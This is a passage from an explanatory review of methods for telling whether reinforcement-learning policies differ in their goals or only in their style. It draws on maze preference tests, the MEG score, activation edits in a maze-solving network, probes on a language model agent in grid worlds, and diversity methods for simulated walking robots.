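| Blue line or yellow gem | Some agents lost much of their ability to navigate |

If the agents had been seeking yellow things, the line's colour should have made little difference as long as it was not yellow. If they had been seeking lines, they should have chosen the line each time. The results fit the earlier explanation that each agent detected the yellow line mainly through the red or the green channel of the image, so a green line attracts only the agents that use the green channel.

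This doesn't explain why so few agents preferred the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected the background textures, which are not equally bright in all three channels. They trained another 100 agents on a plain black background, and the results for red and green lines became much more alike.

They also compared choices within each agent. If the channel explanation is right, agents that prefer a green line to a red one should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line. They generally did, but the first preference explained only 56 percent of the variation in the second. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, so it had perhaps also learned something about shape. When agents trained on a red line, which is visible in only one channel, were offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half of them pursued each, and the researchers could not say why.

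So there was no general answer to whether the agents pursued colour or shape, even when their training was identical. Testing them only with a red line would have suggested that nearly all of them shared a goal, but the test with a green line showed that they did not.

### One score for every object

Brown and Young tested every pair from a much larger set of objects. Their agents moved through random 8×8 mazes and earned a reward of 1 for reaching an object of a given colour and shape, with a small penalty for each step. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal, then trained eight copies of each agent further, one on each of eight red or black goals. They analysed the structure of preferences in the resulting 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. Agents trained with an unrewarded second object in the maze brought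 the total to 298.

The tests used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, which included a colour and two shapes that no agent had trained to reach. For each pair, each agent had 100 runs of up to 200 steps, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if either.

They then asked whether a single score for each object could account for an agent's choices:

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

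This formula does not allow cycles, so an agent that usually chooses A over B and B over C must also usually choose A over C. For each agent, they fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The predictions' accuracy, given earlier as about 90 percent, averaged 89.73 percent over nearly all 298 agents. This figure excludes near-ties, where the two objects' shares of the choices differed by less than 10 percentage points.

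The accuracy shows that the agents chose consistently, but they could do so for reasons other than preference. If some objects are easier to detect, and an agent heads for whichever it detects first, a ranking by visibility would predict its choices just as well. Brown and Young found that black, the colour of the maze walls, attracted agents least, and that agents trained on black objects relied on shape instead of colour. Here the difference in visibility during training probably affected what the agents learned to seek, so preference and visibility are hard to separate as explanations.

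### Goals left over from earlier training

The scores also showed that earlier goals persisted. One agent learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross. It remained strongly drawn to blue objects and to diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the red cross. Agents trained in two stages showed the same pattern on average. Two policies with the same final training task can therefore pursue different objects when offered a choice. Testing them in a maze with only a red cross would not reveal this difference.

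When the two goals shared a feature, the first stage also limited what the agent learned in the second. An agent trained first on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model of training. The value v of an object is the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape, and the agent reaches an object that is alone in the maze with probability exp(v) / (1 + exp(v)). Training on an object raises the values of its features until v reaches a fixed target. The values of features that are easier to learn rise more.

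We can work through an example with their estimates. The target is about 1.43, and the learning rates are about 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. Starting from zero and ignoring the interactions between features that the full model includes, the values come to:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 0.81 | 0 | 0.63 |
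| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.63 |

Red is already worth 0.81 when the second stage begins, so the red cross needs only another 0.63 to reach the target, and only part of that goes to crosses. Diamonds keep their value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. The first two rows also match the observed behaviour of real agents. The agent trained on a red cross relied mainly on shape, while the agent trained on a red diamond relied mainly on colour.

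The full model predicts an agent's choices from its training history alone. Its average error was 0.151, where 0 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.368. A version given only the last stage of training scored 0.204, which supports the claim that earlier goals persist. A version given both goals but not their order scored 0.153, so including the order improved predictions little overall, though it mattered when the goals shared a feature.

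The main weakness is that each combination of training stages had only one random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek showed that agents with identical training can end up with different preferences, so a difference between any two of the 298 agents could be due to the seed rather than the training history. Averages over many agents with related histories are more reliable than individual cases. All the agents also used the same kind of network and training algorithm, and all the tests were in mazes. Brown and Young think shape was important because of the kind of network they used.

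### A protocol for comparing two policies

Together, these experiments suggest four interventions for comparing two policies. Suppose both earn similar rewards by reaching an object, which was always in the same place in training. Each might be seeking the object, seeking the place or repeating a memorised route. The hypotheses predict different results:

| Intervention | Seeks the object | Seeks the place | Repeats a route |
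|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the object with a different one | Follows the object to its new position | Goes to the old position | Makes the old moves and arrives at the old position |
| Remove the object | Searches, or moves with no consistent destination | Goes to the old position | Makes the old moves |
| Block the usual route | Finds another way to the object | Finds another way to the old position | Gets stuck or ends up somewhere else |
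| Offer pairs of objects in varying positions | Chooses by the objects' features | Chooses whichever is nearer the old position, or neither | Makes the old moves whatever the objects are |

If both policies match the first column in every test but take different routes, the difference is stylistic. Blocking one policy's usual corridor is especially informative, because if that policy then takes the other's corridor, it was using its own only as a means. If one policy matches the first column and the other matches the second, the difference is motivational. Two policies that both seek objects can also have different goals, since one may choose by colour and the other by shape, as with the yellow gem and the red line. The pairs are needed to detect this difference.

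Researchers should test both policies on the same levels from the same starting positions. They should first run the levels unchanged, and then with a change that should not matter, such as a new background pattern. If this neutral change affects behaviour as much as the swap does, the swap provides little evidence about goals.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference. If one policy chooses an object 80 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, about 40 runs of each give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Distinguishing 80 percent from 75 percent takes about 1,100 runs of each. Testing many pairs also produces false alarms. With 276 pairs, two identical policies would appear to differ on about 14 of them at the same significance level. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found one agent out of 512 that seemed to prefer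 cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but the preferences were so slight that they attributed the cycle to chance.

Predictions for removing the object need particular care because a policy without a target doesn't necessarily move at random. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek made both objects invisible, some agents still came across one in 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for random movement. These agents may have been searching efficiently. The relevant result is whether they keep returning to the same place, not how purposeful they look.

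### Perception, avoidance and unfamiliar scenes

An agent may choose one object over another because it has trouble seeing the second. The simplest check is to present each object on its own. If an agent goes straight to a red line when nothing else is there, but goes to a gem when both are present, trouble seeing the line is unlikely to explain the choice. If it doesn't go to the line even when the line is alone, it may be unable to see the line or may not be pursuing it. Researchers can then compare the policy's action probabilities with and without the line in view. If the probabilities are the same everywhere, the line has no influence on the policy's behaviour. If they differ, the network detects the line but the agent does not pursue it. Researchers can also investigate this by editing the network's activations directly.

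The same fact about an agent can be described as a perceptual failure or as a different goal. Two of the 512 agents trained on a white line did not prefer it to a yellow one. White differs from yellow only in the blue channel, which these agents seemed to ignore. An agent that can't tell white from yellow cannot seek white lines in particular, so its goal is broader than that of an agent that can. This counts as a difference in goals, since the two agents would go to different objects. But it would be wrong to say that the agent with the broader goal had considered both lines and liked them equally.

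An agent that avoids one object can look as if it strongly prefers the other. In the simple maze, an agent with a full preference reaches its chosen object first in only about 80 percent of runs, because it sometimes touches the other object by accident. Some agents trained on a red line exceeded this rate when the alternative was a blue or green line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these agents may have perceived the other line as a wall and gone round it. A policy that touches the other object less often than it would by accident is therefore probably avoiding it.

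Changing one feature at a time can also miss goals that depend on a combination. A policy might seek red crosses without being drawn to red rings or blue crosses. Brown and Young's data contain some evidence of this. The error was 0.092 when they fitted a separate score to each object for each agent, but at least 0.125 when they required each object's score to be the sum of a colour value and a shape value. To detect such goals, researchers need to change two features separately and then together, and check whether the joint effect equals the sum of the separate ones.

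The most difficult problem is that an intervention may produce a scene unlike anything in training. CoinRun agents had never seen what lies beyond the end wall, and maze agents trained on one object had never faced two. The white-line agent that broke down when both lines were a single primary colour is another example, although each line would look ordinary to a person. Attempts to make a test cleaner can have the same effect. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained agents on a grey background, which made every line colour visible in all three channels. This removed the difference between the red and green lines, as they expected, but many more agents lost the ability to navigate.

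Researchers can reduce this problem by varying irrelevant features during training, so that unusual scenes are less unfamiliar to the policy. For example, they could include mazes with several objects, only one of which is rewarded. But Brown and Young found that an unrewarded object in training affects how much an agent values that object's features, so this precaution can itself change the goal. For policies that someone else has already trained, it is better to start with the smallest change that separates the candidate goals and increase it only while both policies remain competent.

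## Goals as predictions and as internal representations

Interventions show how a policy responds when one feature of its environment changes, but they don't measure how well a proposed goal explains those responses. One way to measure this is to treat the goal as a prediction and score it against the policy's choices. Another is to look inside the network for whatever represents the goal, alter it, and see whether the policy goes somewhere else.

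### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts choices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). MEG scores a policy against a candidate utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome much as a reward function does. The score is how much better the candidate predicts the policy's choices than random guessing does.

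A candidate goal predicts nothing without an assumption about competence, so MacDermott and colleagues consider agents at every level, from one that maximises the utility to one that acts at random. For each level of average utility, they take the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the agent. For a single decision, this policy chooses action d in situation s with probability

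π_β(d|s) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of d in s)

At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the agent picks the better action more reliably. The form is the same as in the entropy-regularised model, with β in place of 1/λ. But here nobody has to know β in advance, because the measure uses whichever value predicts the policy best:

MEG = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(d|s) − log(1/n))]

Here n is the number of available actions, the sum is over the decisions in a run, and E is the average over the policy's own behaviour. Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because the best β halves.

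Their example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a row of cells, with cheese equally likely to be on the left or the right. The utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 otherwise. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best β gives the correct direction the same probability, 0.8, and the average log probability of the mouse's choices is −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse's MEG for cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random has a MEG of 0.

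A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative and consistent avoidance is as predictable as consistent pursuit. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds this undesirable can make the score negative whenever the policy does worse than random. Comparing goals requires this correction, since a cheese-seeker and a cheese-avoider could otherwise get the same score.

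### Comparing the scores of two policies

Suppose one mouse always goes to the cheese and another always goes right. We can score both for two candidates, "get the cheese" and "go right", and vary how often the cheese is on the right:

| Runs with the cheese on the right | Mouse that seeks the cheese | Mouse that goes right |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | Cheese 0.69, right 0 | Cheese 0, right 0.69 |
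| 90 percent | Cheese 0.69, right 0.37 | Cheese 0.37, right 0.69 |
| 100 percent | Cheese 0.69, right 0.69 | Cheese 0.69, right 0.69 |

The scores separate the mice completely in the top row and not at all in the bottom row, where the environment is non-distinguishing. The middle row shows why it helps to score several candidate goals. The right-going mouse scores 0.37 for the cheese there, so someone who scored only the cheese might mistake it for a clumsy cheese-seeker. A cheese-seeker that went towards the cheese nine times in ten would get the same score for the cheese, but only 0.22 for going right.

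MEG can also give the same score to policies that differ only in style. On the 5×5 grid, suppose each run lasts eight moves and the candidate goal is to be on the coin's cell at the end. There are 4⁸ = 65,536 sequences of eight moves, and 70 of them succeed. A competent coin-seeker with no other preference would take each successful sequence with probability 1/70, so any policy that always takes the same successful sequence scores log(65,536/70), or 6.84. Policies A and B both get this score. It is 4.25 below the highest possible score, log 65,536 or 11.09, because the coin goal doesn't predict which successful route a policy takes.

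But a more detailed candidate goal can also predict the route. Adding the earlier small bonus for the top-left cell makes only A's route optimal. A then scores 11.09, while B still scores about 6.84. The candidate with the bonus also predicts A better than the coin alone does. So A and B have the same goal if the coin is the only candidate, but different goals if the list also includes the coin with the bonus.

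MacDermott and colleagues found the same effect in a grid world where an agent has to reach a goal while wind sometimes pushes it towards a cliff. They widened the goal from one square to four and scored the best policy for each version. The policy's score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because a wider goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence of trying. When they instead used a neural network to find the utility function that best predicted the policy, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted it better than the true reward did. Choosing the goal with the highest score would therefore have meant choosing one narrower than the reward the policy was optimal for.

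The score also depends on how a policy makes mistakes. In the same grid world, a policy that took a random action 10 percent of the time scored only 2.4 for the true reward. The drop may be so large because, in MEG's model, mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, whereas this policy was just as likely to act randomly beside the cliff as elsewhere. A lower score for one policy therefore doesn't by itself show that it has a different goal.

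A high score also doesn't show that the policy seeks an outcome for its own sake. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a policy's decisions affect an outcome only through an intermediate state, the policy scores at least as highly for the intermediate state as for the outcome, when each is scored with its best utility function. For example, someone who can only get to a meeting by catching a particular train will score at least as highly for catching the train as for getting to the meeting.

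Comparing two policies against the same candidate goals therefore supports a limited conclusion. If one candidate predicts the first policy much better and another predicts the second, in environments where the candidates imply different behaviour, then the policies differ in goals relative to that list. If their scores match throughout, an unlisted candidate could still separate them. The researcher also needs to run both policies from the same range of situations. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start takes them to different parts of the environment.

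### Redirecting a maze-solving network

MEG uses only behaviour, whereas Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for a goal inside a network. They studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner.

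Mini and colleagues first tried to predict whether the network would go to the cheese or the corner. In 5,239 runs, the routes to the two places split at some square, and the network reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these. A model using only three distances (from the cheese to the corner, and from the cheese to the splitting point in steps and in a straight line) predicted the outcome with 82.4 percent accuracy. The straight-line distance mattered even when the number of steps was the same, although an efficient agent would ignore it, so the network seems to respond to how close the cheese looks. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. We could also describe it as having one goal in which both places have value, but cheese has less value the farther away it is.

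About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers that roughly maps onto the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected them and found 11 whose values were high at the position of the cheese. To check whether the network used this information, they replaced the values in those 11 channels with values from another maze. The network's most likely move at the splitting point changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected behaviour mainly through the location of the cheese.

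Another control gave weaker support. Averaged over every free square in 30 mazes, the replacement in the channels that seemed to track the cheese changed the action probabilities by 1.26 percent when the cheese was in a random place and by 0.88 percent when it was in the same place. For 11 other channels picked at random, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 percent. The location of the cheese mattered only in the channels that seemed to track it, and even there it accounted for less than a third of the effect of replacing them.

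Mini and colleagues then redirected the network by changing just one of the 32,768 numbers in these channels. Setting a number in channel 55 to 5.5 often made the network go to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. They measured the effect in mazes without cheese, as the average probability of the correct move at each step on the direct path to the target. On 13×13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These averages are much higher than the chance of completing the whole path, since a policy with a 0.647 chance of the correct move at every step would follow a ten-step path exactly only about 1 percent of the time. The edit worked best near the network's usual path to the corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

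They also recorded how the network's activations differed with and without cheese in the maze, and subtracted this difference, the "cheese vector", while the network ran. This made the network much less likely to go to the cheese. In most of the mazes they inspected, subtracting the vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A vector from one maze worked in a second maze only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its position in the first, and adding the vector had no effect on cheese-seeking. These results suggest that the vector represents where the cheese is, not how strongly the network prefers it.

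### A language model in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, and took measurements inside its network. They gave the model a text drawing of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time, so the goal came from an instruction and not from a reward for this task. The 300 grids ranged in size from 7×7 to 15×15 and in layout from open floors to mazes.

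The model's share of optimal moves fell from 97.3 percent on the smallest grids to 78.7 percent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the goal square rather than favouring one direction. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

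It was also drawn to useless keys. With the door gone, it still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. In grids with two equally short paths, one of which had a useless key on it, it picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs. Choosing that path doesn't make the route longer, so it could be a matter of style, like A's preference for the left edge. A detour to the key does, so it is better evidence that the key itself attracts the model. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games.

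To find out what the model represented, they trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict some fact from a network's activations. One probe predicted what was in each cell of the grid with about 70 percent accuracy, and the positions it predicted for the agent and the goal were on average less than two cells off. A linear probe was only 39.1 percent accurate on 11×11 grids, so the information was not in a simple form.

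Arghal and colleagues then asked whether the model's mistakes made sense given this blurred map. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. In some apparent failures, then, the model may be pursuing the goal competently with a mistaken idea of where things are. Similarly, two policies could seek the same thing and behave differently only because one has a poorer map. But some mistakes would also be optimal on an unrelated map by chance, since in an open grid about half of all moves bring the agent closer to any given cell. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded one. The fit to the decoded grid improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes any move more likely to count as optimal.

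Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves. It got the next move right 66.5 percent of the time from activations recorded after the model had reasoned about its move, compared with 41.5 percent from activations recorded before it. Longer plans were easier to decode before the reasoning, but even then the probe got the first five moves right in only 7.3 percent of cases. Random guessing would be right 0.1 percent of the time, but this is a weak baseline because real paths often repeat the same move.

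Changing the activations was much less successful than reading them. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere, but the model's choices changed only if they replaced them in every layer and at particular positions in the text. Editing a single layer at the positions where they had trained the probes did not change its choices. The probes show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it in that form. Mini and colleagues have stronger causal evidence from a much smaller network.

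### The objection that goals cannot be measured objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that neither approach measures an objective property of a system. In their view, a goal-directedness score describes how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it, and a different model could give a different score.

Their most serious argument is about how finely to specify a goal. If a mouse runs to some cheese, its goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, protein, or an end to its hunger. A tennis player who wins by a wide margin might have aimed to win, or to win by that margin. We can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to tell whether a system is directed at the outcome with the condition or without it. The answer determines whether two policies that both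 win, one narrowly and one easily, differ in their goals or only in their style. MEG makes the problem worse, because adding the right detail raises the score, as the bonus for the top-left cell did for A. In the extreme case, MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for a purely descriptive reward.

Looking inside a network does not settle how finely to describe its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that different networks, or different parts of one network, can implement the same goal in entirely different ways. A goal may also depend on facts outside the network. A mouse might learn to look for something yellow and so reliably find cheese, without anything inside it that stands for cheese. To illustrate the problem, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained probes to identify, from a network's weights,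 which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. This evidence is limited because the probes received raw weights, and running the networks on a few test inputs might easily have distinguished them. Still, the result is a reason not to expect a probe built for one policy to work on another.

They also argue that measures like MEG assume a single agent in an environment that doesn't respond to it. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes intractable. This matters for policies trained in competitive games, where a change in behaviour may be a response to an opponent.

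Some of their other examples are weaker objections to MEG. If there is no cheese in the maze, or if every direction leads to the same result, all behaviour is equally good and MEG gives every policy a score of zero. That is a reason to choose a more informative environment, but it doesn't show that the measure is wrong.

### Testing a claim about stated candidates

The natural reply is to make the claim relative. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, notes that MEG's interpretation is explicit, since it is a score for particular candidate objectives. Two researchers who agree on the candidates, the environments and the model of competence can then run the same test and get the same answer.

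In the tennis example, suppose a player who is ahead can play safely and win 95 percent of the time by a small margin, or attack and win 85 percent of the time by a large one. A player who cares only about winning will play safely. A player who knows the odds and still attacks gives up some chance of winning for a larger margin, so the margin is part of what that player seeks. On the 5×5 grid, a researcher could make A's route along the left edge two moves longer than the others. If A switches to a shorter route, its preference for the left edge was at most a way of choosing between equally good routes. If A keeps to the left edge however long the route becomes, even when that means missing the coin, it seeks the edge in its own right.

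In intermediate cases, the result is how much of the shared outcome a policy will give up to meet the extra condition, and a difference between two policies in this amount is measurable. The reply does not establish how large the amount must be before we call the difference motivational instead of stylistic. If a policy gives up nothing to satisfy a preference, either description remains possible. Researchers could set a threshold in advance, but it would be a convention.

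The reply also does not provide the list of candidates. Clark also accepts that a high score shows only that the behaviour fits some objective, which may not be the agent's own. Different combinations of beliefs and goals can make identical predictions, as different combinations of planners and rewards can, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the possibility that there is no fact about which combination the system has. Identifying the combination is particularly difficult for language models. We can reasonably guess that an animal is motivated by hunger or fear and then infer its beliefs from its behaviour, but with a language model both the motive and the beliefs are unknown. As of September 2026, *Math for AI safety* (2026) still described a mathematical definition of an AI system's goals as pending.

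Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures of goal-directedness may be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. When comparing two policies, this allows a claim such as "these policies agree about the coin and differ about the left edge", but not a claim that they have the same goal unless it specifies the level of detail.

### When internal evidence can separate similar policies

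No behavioural score can separate policies A and C on the training grid, but their networks might differ. If both contain a channel that tracks the coin, a researcher could edit it to mark the bottom-right cell. A should then go to that cell, while C should still go to the top-right corner, revealing the difference without moving the coin. The edit adds little if moving the coin is easy, but it could help when an environment that would distinguish the policies is dangerous, expensive to build or too unfamiliar for the policy to handle. However, edited activations can also be unlike anything in training. Mini and colleagues chose the value of 5.5 by trying a range of sizes on one maze.

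Finding the channel would not be enough to identify a policy's goal, because a policy that avoids coins has to track them just as a coin-seeker does. The same channel could therefore appear in two policies with opposite goals. Only the response to the edit would tell them apart, since one policy would go towards the marked cell and the other would stay away from it. A channel may also have no effect on movement. The CoinRun critic, for example, gave its highest estimate near the end wall, but the policy went past the wall.

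An edit that changes where a policy goes may have changed only what the network detects. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes an agent that learned to reach a specified place in a set of four rooms. When the researchers gave a patch of floor the same internal representation as the goal, the agent often detoured through the patch, even on runs where it later reached the real goal. The agent may have mistaken the patch for its goal, or it may have been seeking anything with that representation. To test preference rather than perception, researchers would need an edit that changes the destination while a probe can still read the correct position of every object. Subtracting the cheese vector would probably fail this test, because it seems to hide the cheese.

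Internal differences can also wrongly suggest that two policies have different goals. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports probes that decode an agent's plan square by square. The same probes applied to A and B would decode different plans, one along the left edge and one along the bottom row, but both plans lead to the coin, so the difference is only in strategy.

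The activity must also predict something that behaviour alone does not. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), which compares simulated agents with fruit flies walking on a ball, trains a decoder to predict the direction of an agent's next turn from its internal activity, then trains the same decoder on the agent's recent speed and turning as a control. If recent movement predicts the turn equally well, the internal activity adds nothing. For two policies that behave alike in training, a measurement of internal activity during training would be convincing if it correctly predicted, before the coin is moved, which policy will follow it.

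## What diverse locomotion policies differ in

Walking robots suit diversity methods because a simple task such as standing leaves a lot of freedom in how to use the limbs. Zahavy and colleagues, whose method keeps every policy close to the best achievable reward, chose locomotion tasks because they expected the solutions to differ in gait, and found that they did. It is harder to say whether the policies also seek different outcomes, because most of these tasks offered only one.

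### Ways of standing and walking

The method, Diverse Successive Policies, first trains one policy on the task reward alone. Each later policy maximises a diversity reward while earning at least 90 percent of the first policy's average task reward. Zahavy and colleagues summarise a policy by its average features ψ, which here are the positions and velocities of the robot's joints, averaged over a run. In one version, the diversity reward in state s is

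r_d(s) = min over earlier policies k of (−ψ_k · φ(s))

where φ(s) lists the joint positions and velocities in that state. The product ψ_k · φ(s) is large when the robot's current posture and movement resemble the average for policy k. The reward therefore favours postures unlike those of whichever earlier policy is closest.

In one task, a simulated dog had to stand. Without the diversity reward, every policy stood on four legs. With it, the dog learned several ways of standing on three legs and still earned a high task reward. A two-legged walker learned eight ways of standing, including balancing on either leg, spreading its legs and stamping. When the task was to walk, one policy lifted its knees high and another kicked its heels up. All but one of the walker policies met the 90 percent requirement. Zahavy and colleagues judged the diversity by eye, since researchers don't agree on how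 to measure it.

The task reward limited how the policies could differ. In another experiment without that reward, the policies differed in more than limb use. A simulated cheetah learned to run forwards, run backwards and jump. A reward for forward speed would have ruled out running backwards.

### Choosing what counts as different

*Quality-diversity* algorithms are another family of diversity methods. They sort solutions by a *descriptor*, a short list of numbers chosen by the researcher, and keep the best solution found for each range of values. Flageat, Allard and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning*, set out two tasks for the same simulated robots:

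| | Forward task | Any-direction task |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptor | Share of time each foot touches the ground | Robot's final position |
| Score | Forward distance + bonus for staying up − motor effort | Bonus for staying up − motor effort |
| Slots for a four-legged robot | 5⁴ = 625 | 100² = 10,000 |

The first task produces different gaits that all go forward, and the second produces policies that end up in different places. The second task's score doesn't reward distance, so all destinations are equally good, and the algorithm collects them because it sorts by final position. Whether diverse policies seem to differ in style or in destination therefore depends on which collection one looks at, and neither collection shows which differences training tends to produce when nobody asks for them.

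*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) uses both kinds of descriptor. It sorts the gaits of a six-legged robot by foot contact and the movements of a robot arm by where the hand ends up.

Even a collection sorted by final position may contain few policies that steer towards a destination. Flageat and colleagues ran each policy for the four-legged robot 50 more times in the any-direction task and sorted the policies again by their average final position. The number of filled slots fell by as much as 80 percent. Many policies had evidently reached their recorded position partly by luck, and an outcome that doesn't recur under the same conditions is not a goal as defined here. A policy that always ends in the same place might still be repeating a fixed sequence of movements, like policy D on the 5×5 grid. Pushing the robot off course halfway through a run would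 show whether it still reaches that place.

### The case for a difference in style

In the forward and standing tasks, the differences between policies are easy to call stylistic, because the policies all move in the rewarded direction or hold the rewarded posture and differ in which limbs they use. The hop and the crawl for which Chen and colleagues inferred separate style rewards also fit this description, since both move the robot forward.

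The 90 percent requirement adds some support because it limits how much of the shared outcome a policy gives up for its preferred means. In the training environment, a dog that meets the requirement gives up at most a tenth of its task reward to keep a leg in the air, but it might give up more in an environment where standing on three legs is harder.

Researchers have also tested diverse policies on damaged robots and under changed dynamics, and the results are impressive. Cully and colleagues built a map of about 13,000 gaits in simulation for their six-legged robot. They then damaged the real robot and let a search algorithm try gaits from the map until it found one that worked well. The table compares the median walking speed of the gaits it found with that of a standard hand-designed gait, in metres per second:

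| Condition | Gait found by the search | Hand-designed gait |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| One leg without power | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| One leg missing | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Two legs missing | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.30 | 0.12 |

In the four conditions with damage, the search typically took about a minute and eight trials.

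Kumar and colleagues tested sets of five policies on three simulated robots. Their method, SMERL, gives a policy a bonus for visiting states that set it apart from the others, but only while its return is close to the best. They put an obstacle in the robot's path, applied a brief force to a joint or switched off some motors. For each change, they ran every policy once, picked the one with the highest return and ran it five more times. SMERL did at least as well as ordinary training on every robot and every kind of change. Five policies trained without the bonus also beat a single policy in all but one of the tests, so part of the benefit came from having five policies to choose from.

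Different policies did best under different conditions. In one test, a simulated cheetah had to reach a target location while a force pushed on a joint. With no force, the five policies had returns between −72 and −133, where closer to zero is better. With a force of 300, their returns were between −223 and −1,239, and the policy that did best in training came second to last. At forces of 500 and 700, the best policy was the one that did worst in training.

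Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, ran a similar test with ten policies for standing and ten for walking. They made four kinds of change to the robot's body or dynamics, and in a fifth test they repeatedly disabled two joints. They ran each policy ten times, then ran the best one 40 more times. Under small changes, the best policy earned about as much reward as a single policy trained only on the task reward. Under larger changes, it earned 1.5 to 2 times as much.

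### Why damage tests measure robustness

When the robot in these experiments loses a leg, a search algorithm chooses another gait and the robot carries on walking. This resembles William James's test for a mind, in which the end stays fixed while the means vary. The algorithm switches gaits because the researchers programmed it to maximise speed. Each gait in the map built by Cully and colleagues is a set of 36 numbers that determine how far, when and for how long each joint swings, and a broken leg leaves those numbers unchanged. The fixed end is therefore a property of the search and gives no information about the goal of any one gait.

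The policies in the other two studies are neural networks that respond to what they observe, but there too the researchers picked a policy by its task reward. Suppose one of the ten walkers pursued a goal other than walking. If this didn't lower its reward in the damaged body, the researchers could have picked it without noticing, and if it did, they would have picked another. We also can't tell what goal a policy pursued from a low return. A cheetah that scored −1,239 may have fallen over, which would be a capability failure, or may have run competently to the wrong place.

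A theorem by Kumar and colleagues helps explain why success under damage cannot settle whether policies pursue different goals. They prove that every deterministic policy within a given distance of the best return is the optimal policy in some version of the task with altered dynamics, an altered reward or both. A policy that suits a robot with a weak joint could therefore also suit a robot with different goals. In their experiments, they changed only the robot's body or its surroundings, not the reward.

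These tests do show that the policies differ in ways that matter, since two gaits that respond very differently to a missing leg are not trivial variants of each other. This is a reason to keep both gaits, but it is only weak evidence about whether the policies have the same goal.

### Different rewards within one task

The argument for style assumes that the policies in a set all trained on the same reward. Strictly speaking, they did not. In both Diverse Successive Policies and DOMiNO, every policy after the first trains on its own mixture of the task reward and a diversity reward. For policy i in DOMiNO, one version of the diversity reward is

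r_i(s, a) = φ(s, a) · (ψ_i − ψ_j)

where j is the policy most similar to i. If policy i holds its left foot higher on average than policy j does, this formula gives it more reward for raising its left foot. Training therefore rewarded both standing and a raised foot, and the finished policy might seek either or both. For DOMiNO, Zahavy and colleagues also found that they could get a more diverse set by lowering the share of the best task reward that each policy had to earn. Some of the diversity therefore came at the cost of task reward, which would not happen if the policies were only choosing between equally good ways of standing.

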